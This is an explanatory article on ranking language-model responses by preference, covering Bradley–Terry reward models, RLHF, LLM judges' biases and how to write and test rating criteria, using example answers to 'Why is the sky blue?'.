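# Ranking language-model responses by subjective preferences: short or long, formal or informal, creative or precise

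## How preference rankings work and why the criterion decides them

Preference ranking is a way of evaluating the text that language models produce. A rater, also called an annotator, labeller or voter in research papers, reads two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or puts them all in order. Developers train models on raters' choices, and public websites use those choices to rank chatbots. The method suits requests that have no single correct answer, so each rater has to decide what "better" means. The quality a rater judges by, such as brevity or formality, is called the criterion.

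### One question, four replies

Consider the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and four possible replies.

> **A.** Air molecules scatter short-wavelength blue light more strongly than longer-wavelength red light, so scattered blue light reaches the eye from every direction.

> **B.** Think of sunlight as a bag of marbles: the air's a pinball table, and the blue ones bounce around the most!

> **C.** Sunlight contains all the visible colours, from violet, at a wavelength of about 400 nanometres, to red, at about 700. Nitrogen and oxygen molecules in the air are far smaller than these wavelengths, and particles of that size scatter light in inverse proportion to the fourth power of its wavelength. Physicists call this Rayleigh scattering. Blue light at 450 nanometres therefore scatters about four times as strongly as red light at 650. An observer who looks away from the Sun sees mainly this scattered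 light, which consists mostly of the shorter wavelengths. Violet light scatters more strongly still, but the Sun emits less of it and the human eye is less sensitive to it. At sunset, light travels a longer path through the air and loses most of its blue, so the Sun and the sky near it appear orange or red.

> **D.** Picture a school letting out for the summer. The doors fly open and sunlight comes charging out, every colour at once. The reds are the big, lazy kids, who stroll straight across the playground and hardly notice anyone else. The blues are the little ones, and they keep bumping into people, because the playground is packed with billions of tiny air molecules. They bounce off in all directions, until there are blue kids running in from every corner of the yard. Now stand in the middle and look up. Wherever you turn, there's a blue one coming at you, and that's why the sky is blue!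 At sunset, the playground is much longer. By the time the crowd reaches you, nearly all the blues have bounced off somewhere else, and it's mostly the reds still strolling home.

None of the four is false. Their order depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Brevity | A and B (about 20 words each), then C and D (about 150 each) |
| Formality | A and C, then B and D |
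| Creativity | D (a whole story), then B (one image), then A and C |

A rater who wants creativity ranks response D first, and one who wants a short, formal answer ranks it last, though both may have read it with equal care.

### Three contrasts

Length is the easiest contrast to measure, since anyone can count words, but responses of different lengths can also differ in content. C covers violet light and sunsets, which A leaves out, so a rater who picks C may want those facts and not care about length.

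Formality depends on vocabulary, grammar and how the writer addresses the reader. C uses "predominate" and "in inverse proportion", while D uses contractions, an exclamation mark and "you".

The contrast between creative and precise is less clear-cut, because a reply can be both. Creative here means inventive, with images, stories or unexpected comparisons, and precise means exact, with literal statements, technical terms or quantities. A writer could, for example, put C's wavelengths into D's playground. OpenAI offers something close to this with ChatGPT's "Quirky" personality, which gives real answers in an imaginative framing.

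Some products have combined these preferences in one setting. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat had a single switch that ran from "Precise" to "Creative". Bing described the precise setting as "factual and concise", as quoted in Endicott's *Bing Chat can now switch between tones*, and Microsoft explained that the creative setting gave longer, more descriptive responses. A user who wanted a long, exact answer had no setting for it. ChatGPT's newer controls are more independent. According to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, users can adjust warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji separately, and turning warmth down is meant to leave an answer just as long and complete.

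The four sky replies have a similar fault. The inventive ones are also the chatty ones, so nobody could tell from a rater's choices whether the rater disliked chattiness or metaphors. A fifth reply that is short, formal and inventive would separate the two qualities: "The atmosphere resembles a customs house, whose officers admit red light without inspection and dispatch blue light to every quarter of the sky."

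Neither end of any contrast is better in general. A physics student probably wants C, and a parent with a six-year-old may want B. OpenAI recommends its "Efficient" style for troubleshooting and code walkthroughs and its "Quirky" style for brainstorming. One person's preference can also change within a conversation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a set of two-step test questions. In one, the user first asks for an explanation of economic indicators and policy, then asks for it again "like I'm five".

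### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Researchers turned to comparison for goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips. They had no scoring rule for a good backflip, so they watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough. They also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to written style. Their raters chose the best of four continuations of a passage by a named criterion, either positive sentiment or vivid description. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model wrote descriptive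 passages that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Even with a named criterion, the researchers themselves agreed on only about 60% of four-way choices about sentiment, compared with 25% for random picks.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a wide range of requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), producing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Their procedure shows how a rater's choice affects the trained model.

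1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, that is, two responses to one prompt with a label for the one the rater placed higher. Four responses yield six pairs; nine yield 36.
3. The team trained a second model, the reward model, on these pairs. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which predicts how the response would fare with raters.
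4. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model that came out of the first step.

The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The ranking depends on the rater's criterion. A rater who wants brevity might rank the sky replies A, B, C, D. A rater who wants creativity might rank them D, B, A, C, which reverses the label on four of the six pairs. A reward model trained on thousands of rankings of the first sort would give high scores to short replies, and the language model would learn to write them. If the rankings favored creativity instead, the language model would learn to write creative replies.

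The InstructGPT procedure worked very well by its own measure, with raters preferring the largest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with "human values" more broadly. The contractors worked from written instructions and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors partly had to guess what the customer had wanted. A second group of contractors, who had contributed nothing to the training data, liked InstructGPT about as much as the first, which suggests that the model had not simply overfit to 40 people. But the second group came from the same vendors, and the paper leaves open how the model would fare where people disagree about what it should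 do.

### What the formula records

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For any two responses A and B, with scores rA and rB:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

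Training starts from the raters' choices and searches for scores that make those choices probable under the formula. For each pair, the training algorithm computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the response the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The algorithm then adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty.

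This calculation leaves out the raters' reasons. Suppose that 100 people compare the sky replies A and D, and 73 choose A. The formula puts A 1 point ahead, whether all 73 wanted a short answer, all 73 wanted a formal one, or some were tired of reading about the playground. Now suppose that 100 people compare A and C, which differ mainly in length, and split evenly because half of them like short answers and half like long ones. The formula gives the two replies equal scores, as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

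The label loses other information too. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct, since the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative shown. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training on it. The accompanying lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, lists what the single score combines: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the layout of the interface.

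Other pairs can narrow down the reasons. If the people who chose A over D also split evenly between A and C, then brevity probably did not draw them to A. The reasons are harder to separate in real responses, because their qualities tend to change together. Lambert's *Beyond "Just Style"* shows two answers to one question, from the same model before and after training on preferences. The information is similar, but the later answer is longer and has more structure and formatting. A rater who prefers it could be responding to any of the three.

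Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise articles, using 60,000 human judgements. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening, and raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The researchers suggested that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and that some raters seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. If the second explanation is right, the models were trained partly to meet a criterion that was not in the instructions.

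### Chatbot rankings and LLM judges

The same arithmetic can score whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, giving each model a single score, whereas a reward model scores each response. They chose pairwise voting because it is hard to hold so many people to a consistent grading rubric. Voters therefore don't have to agree on a criterion, and a model's rank reflects whatever mix of criteria they used, including style.

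Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, in place of the human rater. Zheng and colleagues described three forms of judging: comparing two answers, grading a single answer, and grading with a reference solution. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Developers have since trained models specifically for judging, such as *Prometheus 2*, which grades answers against a written rubric (cited in *AgentJudgeBench*, 2026). Other researchers combine the verdicts of several judges to reduce the effect of each one's biases.

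Two judges can agree on a verdict for different reasons. An LLM judge can print an explanation, and in one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 praised the winning answer as "more helpful, relevant, and detailed". Detail was reasonable to want there, since the user had asked for three examples, but a judge that looks for detail everywhere would put C above A for every reader. Judges also respond to things no reader would count as a quality, such as the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases.

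*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges and found that three favoured longer answers, a Claude model favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A developer who replaces one judge with another may therefore change the criterion without changing the instructions.

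## Writing the criteria that raters apply

A developer can ask raters which response is better with or without defining "better". The best-known experiments that left it undefined date from 2023. They used models that are now several generations old, so those models' error rates no longer describe current chatbots, though raters' habits have probably changed less.

### What raters reward when nobody names a criterion

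In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had two separate groups of crowd workers judge the same 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models had written most of them, and the rest were reference texts from existing datasets. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by "whatever criteria you think are important". The other group answered ten yes-or-no questions about errors, such as whether the text was factually wrong, repeated itself or refused a reasonable request. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

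Refusing to answer lowered raters' scores the most. Factual errors, and changes to information that the user had supplied, lowered them much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but these occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether raters mind harmful or ungrammatical answers. Factual errors mattered less than refusals partly because raters have to look up facts to notice an error, whereas a refusal is obvious.

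In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write more or less assertively, or in simpler or more complex language. Crowd workers judged 1,500 of these texts, and the researchers checked 300 for errors themselves. In texts with no special instruction, the crowd workers reported factual errors 4% of the time and the researchers 20%. The figures were 2% and 25% in assertive texts, and 7% and 13% in cautious ones, so the gap was largest for assertive texts. The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each of the five styles, so the difference between their 20% and 25% amounts to about three texts. But the gap of more than 20 points between the researchers and the crowd workers on assertive texts is far too large for the small sample to explain.

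Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness made an answer seem good or raters perceived good answers as more assertive.

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, which were either correct or had deliberate flaws. The flaws were minor or major factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar, and each kind of answer was written at about 100 words and about 50. One answer with major errors recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing. Crowd workers, a group of 20 experts and two LLM judges compared the versions in pairs. Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, which start at 1000 and rise with each win.

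| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. The gap was a modest 55 points, which means the long, wrong answer would win about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The experts' ratings reversed that order, with the short correct answer winning about 69% of the time. They were experts only in a loose sense, people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

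Both LLM judges preferred a long answer with several minor errors to a short correct one, partly because of their instructions. Wu and Aji reused a prompt from earlier work that told the judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Longer answers usually have more detail, and the prompt's writers had not thought through how that criterion would favor them.

More recent judges differ from people in less obvious ways. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used software to find recurring differences between paired responses and measured how each difference affected which response was chosen. All three LLM judges were more likely to choose responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, with little about flexibility or uncertainty, while people were less likely to choose them. GPT-5.1 chose responses from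 OpenAI's own models 12 percentage points more often than people did. The study highlights features on which people and judges disagreed, so they may well agree more closely on other features.

### Raters' own taste or a shared standard

A developer who wants to know what people like needs a different instruction from one who wants raters to enforce a house style. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own beliefs, as they would in a survey, while in prescriptive annotation they apply one belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. The instruction to use "whatever criteria you think are important" is descriptive, and an instruction to put correctness ahead of formatting is prescriptive.

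The researchers tested the difference on hate speech. Sixty people in three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

- The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Kappa was 0.20.
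- The prescriptive group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. Kappa was 0.78.
- A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition to go on. Kappa was 0.15.

The control group matters most for anyone writing rating instructions, because a short definition did not get people to apply a common standard. They seem to have fallen back on their own views. "Choose the more helpful response, meaning the one that is more useful to the user" is a similar definition. Comparing two chatbot answers is a different task from labelling tweets, but there is little reason to expect a short definition to work better for it.

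The approach also limits what anyone can do with the data. Descriptive labels can show how opinion divides, such as what share of readers prefer the one-sentence sky reply A to the full explanation C, or whether parents and physics students differ. Researchers can also use them to train models that predict the choices of different groups. But the raters have to resemble the people whose taste is being studied, and Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of opinion requires dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. A lone dissenter may have unusual taste or may have clicked the wrong button. A developer who reduces the labels to a majority vote also discards the differences the survey was meant to find.

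Prescriptive labels suit a developer who wants a model to behave in one specified way. Disagreement is then a problem to fix, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. But the labels don't show whether anybody likes the result. A kappa of 0.78 shows that raters followed the guidelines, which they could also do if the guidelines were bad.

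Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets whose creators never decided whether to survey raters' preferences or have raters apply a written standard. If raters split evenly between A and C, the split is a finding about readers in a survey, but a sign that the standard needs work when raters are applying one. If the instructions said only "pick the better one, and bear in mind that users like concise answers", the split could be either. A developer who needs both kinds of information can first ask users what they prefer and then write a standard from the answers.

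### One verdict or several questions

Whichever approach a developer takes, raters can give one overall judgement or answer several narrower questions, and Wu and Aji recommend the narrower questions. When they asked GPT-4 about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, short correct answers had an accuracy rating of 1158 and long answers with several minor errors had 993, the reverse of their order in GPT-4's overall judgements. Crowd workers improved much less. Their accuracy ratings for short answers were 963 for correct ones and 955 for those with several major errors. A separate question about accuracy only helps if raters can tell which answers are accurate or will check them.

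Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known public dataset with a separate rating for each quality. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored more than 21,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness serves as the overall judgement. Verbosity measures how wordy or detailed a response is, without treating length as a merit or a fault.

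When raters score verbosity and helpfulness separately, an analyst can check whether they rewarded length. In HelpSteer2 the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.06, down from 0.26 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94. Wang and colleagues welcomed the low figure for verbosity because a reward model trained on these ratings should not learn that longer answers are better. The correlation could also be near zero if long answers helped on some prompts and hurt on others, in which case length would still matter a good deal to each reader.

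The 0.94 is harder to interpret. Raters may rightly find wrong answers unhelpful, or they may form one impression of a response and give it similar marks on every criterion. Hosking and colleagues found signs of the latter. As an attention check, they sometimes showed raters a response written for a different prompt. Raters marked more factual errors in these responses, even though switching the prompt doesn't change whether a response's facts are true.

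The order of questions also affects the answers. In the same study, raters who had just worked through the list of errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. A developer who wants an overall judgement uninfluenced by the list should therefore ask for it first, or ask raters who haven't seen the list.

Even a narrow question needs a definition, because the same word can stand for different criteria. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes a study that took its material from HelpSteer2 but told its raters that verbosity meant "how appropriate the length and level of detail is". A bloated answer scores low by that definition but high in HelpSteer2, so merging the two sets of labels would mix two different criteria.

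Another option is to give raters a single criterion and describe it each time. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), people and models compared two pieces of code on one quality, using a six-point scale, with a description of that quality beside the code. This makes it clear what each label refers to. However, every criterion needs a separate comparison, and the labels don't show how much each criterion matters to the rater.

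Raters can also explain an overall judgement in their own words. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses, each with a written justification. Raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness score, so the comparisons picked up differences that the 0-to-4 scale had missed.

The justifications give a rough idea of what raters had in mind. In a follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), about half of the justifications contained a word associated with correctness, about half a word associated with coherence, and 31% a word associated with verbosity. These counts depend on how much raters write. Justifications in the follow-up averaged 215 characters because raters were limited to one or two sentences. Those in the earlier dataset averaged 483 characters and mentioned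 every quality more often. Keyword counts also don't show whether a rater meant "detailed" as praise or as a complaint.

Written reasons may also be wrong. Hosking and colleagues doubt that introspection fully reveals a rater's biases, and a rater swayed by a confident tone is unlikely to write that down. The justifications did not help much in training either. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a model picks the better of two responses, while a version trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. The justifications seem more useful to a person who wants to know why a pair got its label.

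### What published instructions ask for

Companies that buy preference data agree on long instructions with the firms that employ the raters. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these documents cover priorities and corner cases in great detail, and that buyers expect to discard more of the early batches while both sides settle what the instructions mean. Few of these documents are public. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has come with both its complete human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The instructions that researchers have published differ mostly in how raters should handle a conflict between two criteria.

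OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations of InstructGPT, reproduced by Ouyang and colleagues, list three criteria: helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A helpful response follows the user's intention, uses clear language and helps with the task. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. The exception is when one response is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject is not high-stakes. The playground story D could therefore beat the literal explanation A for a child's question, even if the rater thought it slightly less accurate. Two raters could easily disagree about what counts as "much" or "slightly".

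Under the HelpSteer2-Preference instructions, raters compare responses on four criteria in a fixed order: following the user's instructions, correctness, formatting, and clarity. A difference on an earlier criterion outweighs any difference on later ones. Supplying a table counts as following instructions if the user asked for one, and otherwise only as formatting. Raters should penalise needless verbosity under clarity, and choose the shorter response when two tie in every other respect. None of the four criteria covers tone. A request for a formal reply would count as an instruction, but without such a request, a rater could only treat formality as a personal preference, for which the instructions reserve the label "slightly better".

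A fixed order is easier to apply than OpenAI's exception, because raters do not have to weigh one quality against another. It can give odd results, since a trivial slip in correctness outweighs a page of muddled prose. The ranking also depends heavily on how each quality is defined. Under the instructions, an incomplete answer is less correct than a complete one, but two raters can follow this rule and still disagree. One who thinks that an explanation of the blue sky should cover violet light and sunsets would choose C over A for correctness. Another who thinks A is complete might find the two equal in everything but length and choose A because it is shorter.

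*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* gives raters numerical weights instead of an order of priority. Its raters, who earned one cent per comparison, saw a "preference vector" that gave helpfulness and verbosity a weight of 0.7071 each, and had to choose the response that fitted it better. The two criteria matter equally, and each weight is 0.7071 because the vector is scaled to a length of one. The instruction doesn't define a common unit for the criteria, so raters can't work out from it how many surplus sentences cancel out one useful fact.

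### From "prefer the shorter answer" to a usable instruction

Suppose a developer gives two strangers the sky replies and the instruction "Prefer the shorter answer". The pinball reply B has 21 words and the one-sentence explanation A has 22. One rater counts the words and picks B. The other sees no real difference in length and picks A because it is clearer. Under this instruction, the one-word reply "Scattering" would rank above both. Neither rater knows whether the person asking is six years old or studying for a physics exam.

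A fuller instruction might read:

> The reader is an adult with no training in physics, who asked out of curiosity and will read the answer once. This reader needs two facts: air scatters sunlight, and it scatters blue light more than red.
>
> 1. If only one response gives both facts correctly, choose it, however long it is.
> 2. If neither does, mark "neither".
> 3. If both do, choose the one with fewer words, using the count on the screen.
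> 4. If those counts differ by less than a tenth of the larger, mark a tie. Do not break the tie by tone, layout or charm.

Now A (22 words) beats C (142 words). A and B tie, as do C and D (137 words). "Scattering" loses to all four because it leaves out the facts. Two raters who have never met should reach the same verdicts, even if one loves stories and the other hates them.

The list of facts has the most influence on the result. If the developer adds a third fact, that the scattered light reaches the eye from all parts of the sky, A now wins outright because it includes this fact and B does not. If raters had each written their own list, only some would have included that fact, and their labels would have differed for a reason unrelated to brevity. It is better for one person to write the list before anyone sees the responses. The intended reader also affects which facts are needed. A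 physics student may need to know that scattering depends on the fourth power of the wavelength. Only C mentions this, so C would win despite its length.

Writing such a list for thousands of prompts is slow. It is faster to have someone check in advance which pairs contain the same facts, and to ask raters about brevity only for those. The threshold of a tenth is arbitrary, and a developer could reasonably choose another. The tie option is worth keeping, because raters who have to choose between A and B will decide by some preference of their own, which will be recorded as a preference for brevity.

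The draft then needs a trial. A few people can independently judge the same 20 or 30 pairs, and the writer can ask them about each pair on which they disagree. While collecting ratings, the HelpSteer2 team had to settle questions about how to apply its criteria, such as whether raters should consider earlier turns of the conversation when judging coherence.

### Formality, creativity and exactness

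"Prefer the more formal answer" needs a setting and a list of things to look for:

> The text will go into a bank's letter to its customers. Choose the response with fewer contractions, slang words and exclamation marks. Length, long words and technical terms do not make a response more formal. If the numbers are equal, mark a tie.

The list omits "you" because a bank can address a customer as "you" in a formal letter. The third sentence is included because people tend to confuse one quality of style with another. When Hosking and colleagues asked for separate ratings of complexity and assertiveness, texts in simple language also got lower ratings for assertiveness. Under this instruction, the reply that compares the atmosphere to a customs house correctly ties with A, because both are formal and the difference in inventiveness doesn't count.

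Raters need separate questions for creativity and precision. For creativity, a rater could choose the response with more images, stories or comparisons that are not stock phrases. For precision, the rater could list the false things each response might lead a reader to believe, and choose the response with the shorter list.

That wording affects how raters judge D. A child could easily conclude from the story that red light travels more slowly, because the reds are "lazy kids" who "stroll" while the blues rush about. In air, all colours travel at practically the same speed. Each statement is acceptable as a metaphor, so a rater who checks only literal statements would find nothing wrong, while one who considers what the child will believe would mark an error. The instruction therefore has to specify which to do. If the developer needs a single winner, the instruction must also specify which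 quality comes first for each kind of request, such as exactness for the dose of a medicine and invention for a bedtime story.

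## Preparing comparisons and collecting judgements

Even a well-written criterion is useless if the two responses don't differ in the quality it names. A rater asked to pick the more formal of two equally formal responses can only guess or mark a tie. If the responses differ in both formality and something else, the rater can choose, but nobody can tell afterwards which difference led to the choice.

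### Changing one quality at a time

The four sky replies have this fault because the two formal ones are also the exact ones. In each of the six pairs, the replies differ in both formality and exactness or in neither, so collecting more votes could not show which quality raters care about.

When two replies differ in both formality and exactness, raters' choices between them don't show how much each trait matters. Suppose a reply earns *f* points for being formal and *e* points for being exact. If reply A is both and reply B is neither, A leads by *f* + *e*. If 73% of raters choose A, the Bradley–Terry formula puts this lead at about 1 point. That fits *f* = 1 and *e* = 0, *f* = 0 and *e* = 1, or even *f* = 3 and *e* = −2, which would mean that raters dislike exactness. To find *f*, a developer needs a pair of replies that differ only in formality.

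Two more short replies solve the problem. The customs-house reply, which we can call E, is formal and inventive. An informal but exact reply might be:

> **F.** It's the air! Its molecules scatter short-wavelength blue light way more than longer-wavelength red, so the blue's coming at you from everywhere.

| | Exact | Inventive |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | A | E |
| **Informal** | F | B |

All four responses have between 21 and 23 words. A and F differ only in formality, so A leads F by *f* points. If those two split the votes evenly, *f* is 0 and exactness accounts for the entire one-point gap between A and B. Comparing E with F is also useful, because a rater who wants formality picks E and one who wants exactness picks F. With the full grid, the developer can test whether the points for formality and exactness simply add together. They don't if raters enjoy slang in a joke but not in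 an explanation, because formality will then help A against F and hurt E against B.

F is A rewritten to be less formal. Rewriting is usually the easier method for real prompts. Someone changes one quality of an existing response and pairs the result with the original. Length is harder to change on its own. Stretching A to C's 142 words without new facts would produce padding, which a rater might reject even if they don't mind long answers. The developer could instead cut C as far as possible without losing a fact, but comparing the two versions would only show whether raters like concise wording, not whether they want fewer facts.

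*JudgmentBench* (2026) used responses prepared at set levels of quality, such as "good" and "excellent", and tested whether raters could recover the levels. Raters did this better by choosing between two responses than by scoring responses on a rubric, a written list of criteria. But the better responses also tended to be longer. The researchers estimate that about 66% of raters' above-chance preference for the higher-quality responses was associated with length. They caution that this need not be a bias, since a better answer may need more words.

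### Checking that a rewrite kept the content

F keeps all of A's facts: air molecules scatter light, blue has a shorter wavelength than red and scatters more, and the scattered blue arrives from every direction. E leaves out the molecules and the wavelengths. So a rater who chooses A over E may want those facts and have no objection to metaphors. A better version of E would include the wavelengths in its customs-house metaphor, even if that made it a few words longer.

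A developer can check a rewrite in three steps:

1. List the facts in the original before anyone rewrites it.
2. Show each version to someone who hasn't seen the other one. This person marks the facts it contains and writes down any that are not on the list.
3. Show both versions to another person and ask separately which is more formal, more inventive and longer. Only the intended quality should differ.

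Agreement between the checkers is a poor guide to how carefully they worked. *PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark that tests when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user. Two people independently checked whether 200 of its pairs were properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of pairs. Yet their kappa was 0, because two people who accept almost everything would agree that often by chance. The pairs may have been excellent, or the checkers may have clicked "yes" without checking carefully. Planting a few faulty rewrites, such as a version of F that omits the wavelengths, would show whether the checkers were catching errors.

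### Choosing, rating and ranking

Once the responses are ready, the developer has to decide whether raters will choose between two responses, rank several at once or rate each one alone.

Ranking replies takes less reading than judging them in pairs. The four sky replies total 322 words, and a rater who ranks them has to read each only once. Judging all six pairs separately would mean reading each reply three times, or 966 words. But a ranking also hides some inconsistency, because it can't include a cycle in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a cycle can appear in separate pairs, and it could be a sign of carelessness or of a criterion that changed along the way.

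Rating each response alone shows whether even the preferred one is good. It is also closer to everyday use, in which people normally see one answer at a time. However, each rater has to use the scale consistently, so that a 5 in the morning means the same as a 5 in the afternoon.

Ratings and choices should produce the same winners. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model. Thirteen crowd workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. Four workers judged each item. The researchers converted the ratings into choices, so that a 5 beats a 4, and compared these with the direct choices for 500 pairs. They also had GPT-3.5, then a common LLM judge, do both tasks for 42,000 pairs.

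| Ratings compared with choices | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie by both methods | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie by one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

People's ratings and choices contradicted each other on 59.4% of pairs, and GPT-3.5's on 58%. These figures include pairs where one method produced a tie and the other a winner. People's ratings and choices gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both methods produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

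Some of the disagreement between ratings and choices must come from having different people do each task. But GPT-3.5 did both tasks and its ratings and choices also disagreed, so differences between people can't be the whole explanation. People may also apply different criteria when they rate a single response than when they compare two. In one example, people comparing two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the dense response alone marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions.

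Whether people rated responses or chose between them also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. They used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people chose between responses, the reward model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. A developer who trains and tests with the same method may therefore overestimate the improvement.

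### Ties and strength of preference

A tie option lets judges record indifference instead of choosing a winner arbitrarily. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one marked a tie and the other picked a winner. If the person who marked a tie had instead picked a winner at random, opposite verdicts would have risen to at least 33%, greatly overstating how much the two disagreed.

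The usual Bradley–Terry training procedure needs a winner, so ties are hard to use. Bansal and colleagues dropped them before training their reward model on choices. The developer should still record them, since many ties between A and F would be good evidence that formality hardly matters to those raters.

The strength of a rater's preference could help determine how far apart a reward model should place two scores. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried three signs of strength: whether raters called a preference "clear" or "slight", how quickly they answered, and how many raters agreed. These signs have no common scale. For example, the same response time may indicate a strong preference from a slow reader and a weak one from a fast reader. ResponseRank therefore uses only the order of the signs within groups of comparisons where that order should be meaningful,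 such as those made by one rater.

1. The method lists the comparisons in a group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
2. For each one, it calculates the gap *s*, which is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the other.
3. It adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 to the end of the list.
4. It adjusts the scores to make the order of the list as probable as possible. The probability that a comparison comes first is e^*s* divided by the sum of e^*s* for the whole list. The same rule then gives the probability of the next place among those that remain.

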